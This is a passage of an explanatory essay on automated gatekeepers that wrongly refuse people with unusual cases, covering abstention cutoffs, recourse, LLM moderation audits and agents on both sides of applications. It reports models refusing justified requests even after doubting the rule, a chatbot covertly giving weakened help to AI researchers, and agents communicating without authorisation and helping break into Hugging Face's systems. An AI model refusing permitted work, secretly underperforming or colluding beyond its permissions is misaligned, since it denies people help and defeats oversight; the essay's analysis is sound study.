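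The table follows 1,000 invented applications. The model's confidence is accurate on average, so about one in ten of its 90%-confident decisions is wrong.

| Confidence needed to decide | Decided by the model | Wrong decisions | Error rate | Passed to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (always decides) | 1,000 | 115 | 11.5% | 0 |
| 70% | 900 | 75 | 8.3% | 100 |
| 85% | 700 | 30 | 4.3% | 300 |
| 95% | 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 500 |

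Engineers use "coverage" to mean the share of cases the model decides. Cutting coverage from 100% to 70% reduces the model's error rate by almost two-thirds, but staff must now decide the 300 hardest cases. If they get 15% of these wrong, they add 45 errors to the model's 30, for a total of 75, compared with 115 when the model decides every case. If they simply accept the model's leaning, the total returns to 115 and the employer has paid for 300 reviews that did not reduce errors.

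C. K. Chow, an engineer at IBM, worked out in 1970 that a system should pass a case on whenever the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of passing it on. If an error costs the employer €100 and a review costs €15, the employer should review any case with more than a 15% chance of error, which gives the 85% cutoff. Few employers have a reason to count the applicant's loss as well, but one that did, and put the total cost of an error at €1,000, would raise the cutoff to 98.5%.

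Abstention would help the payroll clerk. Her score of 0.35 means 65% confidence that she would fail, which is below even the 70% cutoff, so her application would go to a recruiter. A colleague would do worse. He also works at the resort in winter, and he does the payroll at a lakeside hotel every summer. Both employers rehire him each year, so he has twice her experience and no long gaps, but his record shows twelve jobs in six years.

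Suppose the model uses only the number of jobs, and each extra job cuts the odds of success by 40%. The clerk's odds are 0.35 to 0.65, or about 0.54. Six more jobs multiply this by 0.6 six times, giving odds of 0.025, or a 2.5% chance of success. The model's confidence that he would fail is therefore 97.5%, high enough for automatic refusal at every cutoff in the table. Nobody in its training data had more than eight jobs, so the model extrapolated this result from the pattern among people who changed jobs often.

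Many neural networks have the same weakness. Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that a common type of network can become almost certain of its answer as a case moves further from the training data. This happens because the network's confidence measures how far a case lies from the boundary between the two answers, and a very strange case can be far from that boundary.

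The employer could add a separate check for novelty, such as sending staff any record that lists more jobs than any in the model's training data. This would help the colleague, but not someone whose recorded details look ordinary and whose unusual circumstances the form doesn't ask about. Only the applicant is likely to know about those circumstances, so the form could include a box for "this does not describe my situation", and applications with the box ticked could go to a recruiter. Some applicants would tick it without good reason. To save time, the employer could ask for a one-sentence explanation and have the recruiter read that first.

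Erik Jones and colleagues showed in 2021 that abstaining more often can raise a model's overall accuracy while lowering its accuracy for some groups, because its mistakes about those groups have high confidence scores. An employer should therefore also have staff check a random sample of the model's high-confidence decisions.

Passing a case on also takes time. A recruiter may reach the clerk's application a week after the employer has filled the job. An unemployed person whose claim waits months for an official goes without money, even though no system has refused the claim.

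### Telling people what to change

Algorithmic recourse tells a refused person how to get a different result. Software searches for the smallest change to the person's details that would move the score past the threshold, counting only changes the person could make. In symbols, it looks for the *x′* that minimises c(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ t, where x is the person's current details, x′ is the changed details, c measures the size of the change, f gives the score and t is the threshold. A lender might tell an applicant that paying off €2,000 of card debt would be enough. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice suggested a similar kind of explanation, in which the person is told how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

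This advice can be useful when the requirement is reasonable and the person can meet it. Households in Jharkhand needed to know that they would lose grain unless they linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card. Lenders can also run the search before they start using a model. In 2019, Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu developed a method that checks whether each person has any realistic way to gain approval. A model that leaves many people with no way to gain approval relies too heavily on things they can't change.

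For the payroll clerk, the search would find that she would qualify with four jobs in the past six years instead of six. Under the simple model above, removing two jobs would raise her score to 0.6. She can't remove past jobs from her record, so the practical advice is to leave the resort and take a permanent job elsewhere. One winter job would then drop out of the six-year period each year. After two years her record would show four winter jobs and the new one, which is still one too many. After three years she would qualify.

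The advice is accurate, and it is fair by the model's standards, since anyone with her record would receive it. But following it would mean spending three years giving up work she does well in order to resemble the people the model already approves. She might still be refused, because the institution may have retrained the model by the time she returns. A lender or employer could at least protect people who act on its advice by promising to honour it for a fixed period.

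With recourse, the clerk learns what the model rewards, but the employer doesn't learn that its form has no place for returning seasonal staff. The same message could ask her what the form missed, and the employer's staff could collect the answers and look for recurring cases.

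## Tests of language models and agents as gatekeepers

Unlike an older classifier, a language-model reviewer can consider the payroll clerk's explanation of her gaps. To test whether this makes language models better at unanticipated cases, researchers could collect unusual cases, ask the people who wrote the policy which ones they want to admit, and run both kinds of system on all the cases.

Two studies from April 2026 provide evidence on how well language models apply written rules, but neither directly tests whether the models refuse legitimate cases that the rules did not anticipate. One compares two ways of scoring a moderation model on a very large number of mostly ordinary decisions. The other compares three systems built on language models, on only 11 cases.

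### Decisions the rules can support

Companies usually test a moderation model by checking how often it agrees with past human decisions. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) argues that this method marks many reasonable decisions as errors, because rules often permit more than one answer. Both authors work for Reddit, a discussion site where each community adds its own rules to the company's.

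A second language model audited each proposal to approve or remove a post. It received the proposal, the post, the rules and the community's past decisions. It had to cite a rule and consider whether the same rules could support the opposite decision before grading the proposal as clearly supported, arguably supported or indefensible.

The moderation model's score depended heavily on the measure. In a random sample of 26,902 decisions, it scored 45.7% on a standard measure of agreement with human labels, but the auditor found 92.3% of its decisions defensible. In a second sample with more contested posts, the model and the human moderators disagreed 6,760 times. The auditor judged the model's decision indefensible in 1,311 of these cases, or 19%. In the rest, either the rules allowed both answers or the moderator had relied on something nobody had written down.

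An unusual case often needs a concept that the rules do not contain, but under this test any decision that depends on such a concept is indefensible. Refusing the payroll clerk would be clearly supported, because her gaps are seven months and the limit is six. Admitting her because the same resort rehires her every winter would be indefensible unless the policy mentioned rehiring. A reviewer could therefore score very well and still refuse everyone whose case the people who wrote the rule had overlooked.

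More detailed rules leave fewer decisions that could go either way. O'Herlihy and Català audited 37,286 decisions from r/AskReddit, a large community with unusually detailed rules, three times. With only the rules' headings, the auditor found that 18.2% of decisions could have gone either way. Adding short descriptions cut this to 8.8%, and adding the full text with exceptions and worked examples cut it to 7.4%. Among removals, the share fell from 32.0% to 10.2%. These results are consistent with H. L. A. Hart's view that uncertainty about how rules apply can be reduced but not eliminated.

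The two researchers also propose a gate that would let Reddit automate decisions only in communities where the auditor finds at least 90% of decisions defensible and no more than 15% ambiguous. In a test on past decisions from 270 communities, the gate left 78.6% of decisions automated and cut the indefensible share of those by about half, from 5.66% to 2.72%. The paper reports a 64.9% reduction in risk, apparently because it also counts the fall in the number of automated decisions. Reddit had not used the gate on live posts.

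A gate that decides whether to use the model for a whole community does little for a single unusual post. If a community produces 10,000 decisions and the model mishandles all 50 posts of a kind nobody has seen before, its error rate rises by half a percentage point. The model would probably still pass, and those 50 authors would get automated decisions because the community's other posts were easy to judge.

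Checking the model's confidence in each case wouldn't reliably catch them either. The auditor's stated confidence stayed between 95% and 99% even in cases where its verdict could reverse. When the researchers ran the audit 1,000 times on each of 100 contested cases, it returned "indefensible" in more than 10% but fewer than 90% of runs for 44 of the cases. Repeating the audit reveals this instability but takes more computation, and it wouldn't expose a reviewer that misreads a new case the same way every time.

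### Eleven insurance appeals

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval before a treatment, a practice called prior authorisation. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, tested language models on appeals against insurers' refusals. The correct decision could be to overturn the refusal, uphold it, approve part of the treatment, or send the case back because the insurer's notice was defective.

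Seck built a system that retrieves evidence, checks it against the rules, challenges its own conclusion and then decides whether a person must approve the result. He compared it with two simpler systems, one that used a single prompt and one that used a first prompt to write a plan and a second to carry it out. He reports that the three systems got 10, 6 and 5 answers right out of 11, but his case-by-case results add up to 9, 5 and 4.

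Eleven cases are too few to establish whether Seck's system or the single prompt is better. In four cases only one of the two was right, and each time it was Seck's system. If the two were equally good, one of them would be right in all four about one time in eight. Seck also chose the cases himself, to expose weaknesses that he had designed his system to avoid, and he acknowledges that the set is too small for general claims about accuracy.

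The language models in the two simpler set-ups mostly erred by approving too much, not by refusing legitimate requests. In 11 of their 13 combined errors, they approved the whole treatment when they should not have. In one case, the planning step correctly found that the patient did not meet the insurer's criteria, but the next step approved the treatment anyway.

All three systems ruled for the patient in the three cases where the patient should have won outright. But a system that wrongly refused half of all deserving patients would still have a one in eight chance of getting all three right. In two of these cases the insurer had made a factual mistake, and in the third a state law overrode the insurer's criteria, so none of them was unanticipated.

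Seck cares less about a system's accuracy than about whether it stops for a person when it is wrong. His system made two errors and stopped for a person both times. But it stopped in seven of the 11 cases, according to his case-by-case results, and a system that stopped in seven cases at random would have caught both errors 38% of the time.

### Chatbots that refuse harmless requests

A general-purpose chatbot acts as a gatekeeper when it decides which requests to answer. Early tests of unnecessary refusals used questions that only sound dangerous, such as a shop owner asking how shoplifters operate. By September 2026, these tests were almost too easy for chatbots. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the classic test sets as "close to saturated" across six models. However, these questions are no longer unanticipated, because developers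 have had them for years.

Models did much worse when the request actually involved breaking a rule but the user had a good reason. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used a language model to write 1,290 requests for help getting round rules. Some rules were fair, and others were unjust, absurd, badly applied or imposed by someone with no right to impose them. In a further group, the rule was sound but the user had a compelling case for an exception. Eighteen model configurations from seven families declined 75.4% of the requests in which the user had a good reason to break the rule.

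Requests with a case for an exception are closest to the payroll clerk's situation, and the models helped with 22.7% of them, the lowest rate of any group. Many requests touched on knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, but the models still declined 59.6% of the requests that did not. Being more helpful in general did not solve the problem, since Grok 4 helped with 58% of the justified requests but also with a third of the requests to evade fair rules.

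In more than half of their refusals, the models had discussed whether the rule should be followed, and they often refused even after recognising that it was doubtful. In Seck's study, the planning prompt flagged that a patient failed the criteria, but the system still approved. In both studies, a model's reasoning about a policy did not determine its decision. Alkhatib and Bernstein thought software could replace an official only if it reflected on a new case before deciding, but reflecting helps only if the software then acts on its conclusions.

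The 75.4% overstates the harm to users, because Pattison and colleagues counted a reply as declining if it offered only sympathy or directed the person to a legal route. For someone a form has wrongly rejected, "write to the recruiter and explain" may be the best advice available. The researchers also excluded requests for help with a complaint, so the result doesn't show how models respond to those.

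### Researchers stopped by safety filters

Some developers add a separate classifier that screens requests before the main model answers. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users and accepted it because the model could help someone make a biological weapon. A student who asked about cell division and got the weaker model was therefore affected by a deliberately strict policy.

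In August 2026 Anthropic announced an updated classifier. The company had rewritten the rules for what to block, asked experts to comment, generated new training examples and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, biology questions went to the weaker model about 85% less often. That figure counts all diverted questions, not just those diverted by mistake, so it doesn't show how many of the questions still diverted were harmless. The fix took several weeks, and a trained classifier keeps applying its old boundary until somebody retrains it, even if its policy is written in plain language.

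Anthropic still diverts questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and says that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research. The same question can come from a vaccine developer or a terrorist. This is the problem of partial observability that the payroll clerk faces, but with far higher stakes. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that a filter examining only the text must get some of these cases wrong, and proposes that developers verify who is asking.

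Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that Anthropic described five such cases in September 2026. Because these cases involved scientists, proof that someone is a scientist can't be enough on its own. Verification also creates another gatekeeper, which may have no category for a capable researcher who is between jobs or works outside a recognised institution.

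In the OpenAI forum post *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user describes leaving the company's coding agent, Codex, to work overnight on a research task before a deadline. Codex stopped and displayed a notice that eligible researchers could apply for access. This is one person's account, and it doesn't establish whether the request was safe, but it illustrates that a filter can stop an agent when nobody is there to rephrase the request.

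Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened help to some AI researchers and developers without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The share could be far higher among people who develop AI, and someone who doesn't know about a refusal can't appeal it. Users can also miss a disclosed switch to another model. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log, so people testing Fable 5 had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

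### What US agencies say they use

Laboratory tests don't show which systems already make decisions about people. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares three editions of the US government's annual inventory of its agencies' AI uses. The number of entries rose from 710 in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025.

These entries do not show how many language models review applications or claims. Generative AI accounted for 57.8% of the 2025 entries on human resources, but those tools could be screening applicants or drafting advertisements. The 2024 inventory included a question on whether a system could act without direct human involvement, and the answer was no for more than 60% of entries. The 2025 edition omitted the question.

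Agencies must give more detail about deployed systems they classify as high-impact, meaning that the output can significantly affect people's rights or safety. They reported established training for operating staff in only 18.1% of the entries for these systems. The Justice Department described its training as in progress in every case, and the Department of Veterans Affairs left every answer blank. The true share may be higher, since Veterans Affairs filled in most of its missing answers after the researchers' edition appeared. Agencies that reported training did not say whether staff learned when to overrule the software.

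The answers on appeals are even sparser. Das and colleagues could match only 26 systems for which agencies had to answer the question in both 2024 and 2025. Nine had an answer in 2024 and a blank in 2025, and one had a blank in 2024 and an answer in 2025. A person looking for an appeal would not find one in a blank answer, but the agency may still offer it.

The one answer that changed in substance was about Homeland Security's Hurricane Score, which helped staff decide how strict a person's requirements should be. The department described an established way to contest the outcome in its 2024 entry, but said in its 2025 entry that the law ruled out an appeal. It did not explain the change, and it retired the system in July 2026.

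An agency can also avoid the questions by reclassifying a system. Of 272 systems that agencies had described in 2024 as affecting rights or safety, 44 were no longer in the high-impact category a year later, and most of those entries gave no reason or only a stock sentence to explain the change. Some of these changes may have been correct. The inventories are the agencies' own descriptions and don't show how many people a system wrongly refused.

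### When every check must say yes

As institutions automate more steps, one undertaking can involve many gatekeepers. Someone who starts a small business may need a bank, a tax office, an insurer, a payment company and half a dozen others to accept the application. If each of *n* independent checks wrongly stops a share *p* of honest people, the share stopped at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of ten checks wrongly refuses 3% of the time, this gives the 26% from the earlier example of the new tenant. The figure falls to 3% if all ten share one model's mistakes. The table adds a person with unusual circumstances, whom each check wrongly refuses 20% of the time. It also compares the business owner with a job applicant who needs only one acceptance.

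| | Ten independent checks | Ten checks with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Needs all ten, 3% error: stopped at least once | 26% | 3% |
| Needs all ten, 20% error: stopped at least once | 89% | 20% |
| Needs one of ten, 3% error: refused by all | practically none | 3% |
| Needs one of ten, 20% error: refused by all | practically none | 20% |

Shared errors help the business owner and hurt the job applicant. Real gatekeepers probably fall between the two columns, since language models from different companies share many but not all of their mistakes. If five of the ten checks used one model and five used another, the checks would stop about 6% of honest people at the ordinary error rate.

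An error rate that seems low for one check can be too high for a series of them. For ten independent checks to stop only 3% of honest people overall, each would need an error rate of about 0.3%. Even if each institution wrongly refused only 3% of honest applicants and corrected half of those mistakes on appeal, 14% would still fail somewhere, and many of the others would have had to win an appeal first. If all ten institutions used the same model, one correction could clear all ten checks, provided that someone has the authority to make it and the other nine institutions receive it.

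### Agents on both sides

An AI agent could do much of the work of getting through such a chain. It could find the right form, collect old payslips, notice that a refusal cites the wrong rule and draft the appeal. For the payroll clerk, it might ask the employer whether seasonal work counts before the gap filter rejected her. These are forecasts, and the experiments give only partial guidance on how such agents would behave.

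The agent may itself decline to help, which would make it the first gatekeeper the person faces. If it behaved like the models that Pattison and colleagues tested, it would often express sympathy for someone with good grounds for an exception but not help them get past the obstacle.

An agent may also meet gatekeepers that block agents. Agentic Commerce Bench, described earlier, found that fraud checks gave many honest shopping agents the highest risk score. A person who relies on an agent because of a disability could be refused because of how the agent clicks. Fraudsters use agents too, so it would not be sensible to let every agent through. As with the blink test, the institution needs some other proof that a real person authorised the request.

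A subtler risk is that the agent succeeds by changing what the person asks for. Suppose year-round clerical applications lead to an interview 20% of the time, while applications showing the payroll clerk's seasonal history do so 5% of the time. Training an agent to obtain interviews would encourage it to recommend the conventional jobs and describe her winters in conventional terms. The incentive is real, since earlier research found that applicants who used the same AI system as the employer did better than equally qualified people who wrote their own materials. How often agents would steer people like this is unknown. If the clerk took the advice, no employer would refuse her because of her seasonal history, and no record would show that a form had no place for it.

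Institutions would face agents that argue well. In one of Seck's cases, a neurologist described the patient's condition as extremely urgent although the test results did not support this, and both simpler set-ups approved the treatment. Agents could learn to write that way for every applicant. Institutions might respond by giving less weight to all explanations, much as an employer raises its cut-off when everyone inflates their scores. This would most hurt applicants whose explanations are unusual but true.

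Agents may eventually judge the appeals as well. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, sets out seven principles for institutions in which agents do much of the work, with scientific journals as the main example. Törnberg argues that agents should record the reasons for their decisions, and that someone else should be able to reopen a decision through an independent appeal. Reviewers should come from different operators and, where possible, different families of models, and should record their judgements before seeing one another's. Törnberg warns that two agents with different names may share a model and its mistakes, which would defeat the purpose of an appeal from one to the other.

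Törnberg suggests preventing a flood of submissions by having operators earn credits for reviewing other people's work and spend them to submit their own. This could suit a journal with regular contributors, but in a welfare office it would shut out a claimant who appeals only once and has no credits, unless the office gave every claimant some starting credits.

These are proposals for experiments, and Törnberg notes that rules that work for people may not work for agents. He begins with an incident from July 2026, in which about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's security tests found an unauthorised way to communicate. Around 700 of them then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is strong evidence that agents can form working practices their operators did not intend, but it provides no evidence on whether they would treat an unusual applicant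 fairly.

### Officials who see only the summary

Leaving the final decision to a person doesn't guarantee that the person sees what makes a case unusual. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares this problem to imperial China, where emperors kept the right to decide but could not read every report, so they relied on intermediaries to carry, sort and draft documents. Under the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs began as messengers and gained the power to choose which reports reached the emperor first, which let them shape policy without forging anything.

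Niu calls the modern version administrative mediation. An AI system retrieves, ranks and summarises the records and drafts a recommendation, which takes far less time to approve than to check. If the summary of the payroll clerk's application reads "seven-month gap, exceeds limit" and leaves out the resort, a conscientious recruiter with full authority to make an exception will still reject her, because the recruiter has no reason to suspect that one is needed.

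Niu also predicts that capable, digitised governments will absorb such failures before the public notices them. In a comparison of countries from 2016 to 2024, those with greater state capacity and more digital administration had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. This fits the prediction, but it could also mean that capable governments make fewer mistakes, and counts of public incidents can't distinguish the two explanations. Concealment also doesn't require AI. Australian officials kept doubts about income averaging, a simple rule, out of an ordinary cabinet proposal.

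The argument is still a useful guide to what an institution should record. If the institution kept both the full application and the summary, an auditor could count how often the summary left out the applicant's explanation. The institution could also show reviewers the applicant's own words before the system's recommendation, although reviewers would then need more time for each case.

### The lock-in hypothesis

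A larger claim is that language models could narrow what people believe, including their idea of a normal case. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe a loop in which models learn opinions from users, repeat them as advice, and then learn from the users again. Lock-in here means that a set of beliefs becomes dominant and very hard to dislodge. In category lock-in, by contrast, people may know that a category is wrong but can't afford to change the databases.

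Their mathematical model has one AI adviser and N − 1 users, who are all trying to estimate the same quantity from noisy evidence. The adviser gives each user's stated confidence a weight λ₁ (lambda), and each user gives the adviser's confidence a weight λ₂. Users treat the adviser as an independent source, although its view partly consists of their own. They therefore count the same evidence more than once. The group locks in if

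(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

If there are 100 users, the adviser gives each of them a weight of 0.2, and each user gives the adviser a weight of 0.1, the left side is 100 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 2. Each pass through the loop then doubles the weight of existing opinions while new evidence arrives at a constant rate, so early errors soon outweigh anything the users observe later. If both weights were 0.05, the left side would be 0.25, old opinions would fade, and the group would approach the truth.

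The proof shows only that a locked-in group never settles on exactly the right number, so an estimate off by a tenth of a percent counts as false. With millions of users, the condition is easy to meet only if the weights stay the same as the group grows, and Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each voice less in a larger group. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the adviser learns from sources other than its users.

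In a simulation, 100 copies of a small language model held opinions on four controversial topics and repeatedly consulted an adviser, another copy that had read all their opinions. Each time, the group ended near one extreme. The researchers had told the copies to update their views according to how much they trusted the adviser, so the simulation shows how lock-in could happen but does not measure how people behave.

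The researchers analysed a year of real chats between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT, and measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards after each of three model updates. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six versions of the measure pointed to a decline after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant. The researchers don't know why the drops occurred and call for randomised experiments.

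Applying the chat study's result to gatekeepers is a forecast, because the study measured the topics of conversation, not the rules that people write or the exceptions they think of. If policy writers, recruiters and applicants all consulted models that gave the same picture of an ordinary career, fewer of them might think of a clerk who works only in winter. An experiment could test this much more directly by asking some managers to draft a hiring policy with a model's help and others to draft one without it, then counting how many unusual but suitable applicants each policy would turn away. The policies drafted with a model might well turn away fewer of them, since models are trained on text about more kinds of work than most managers have read about.
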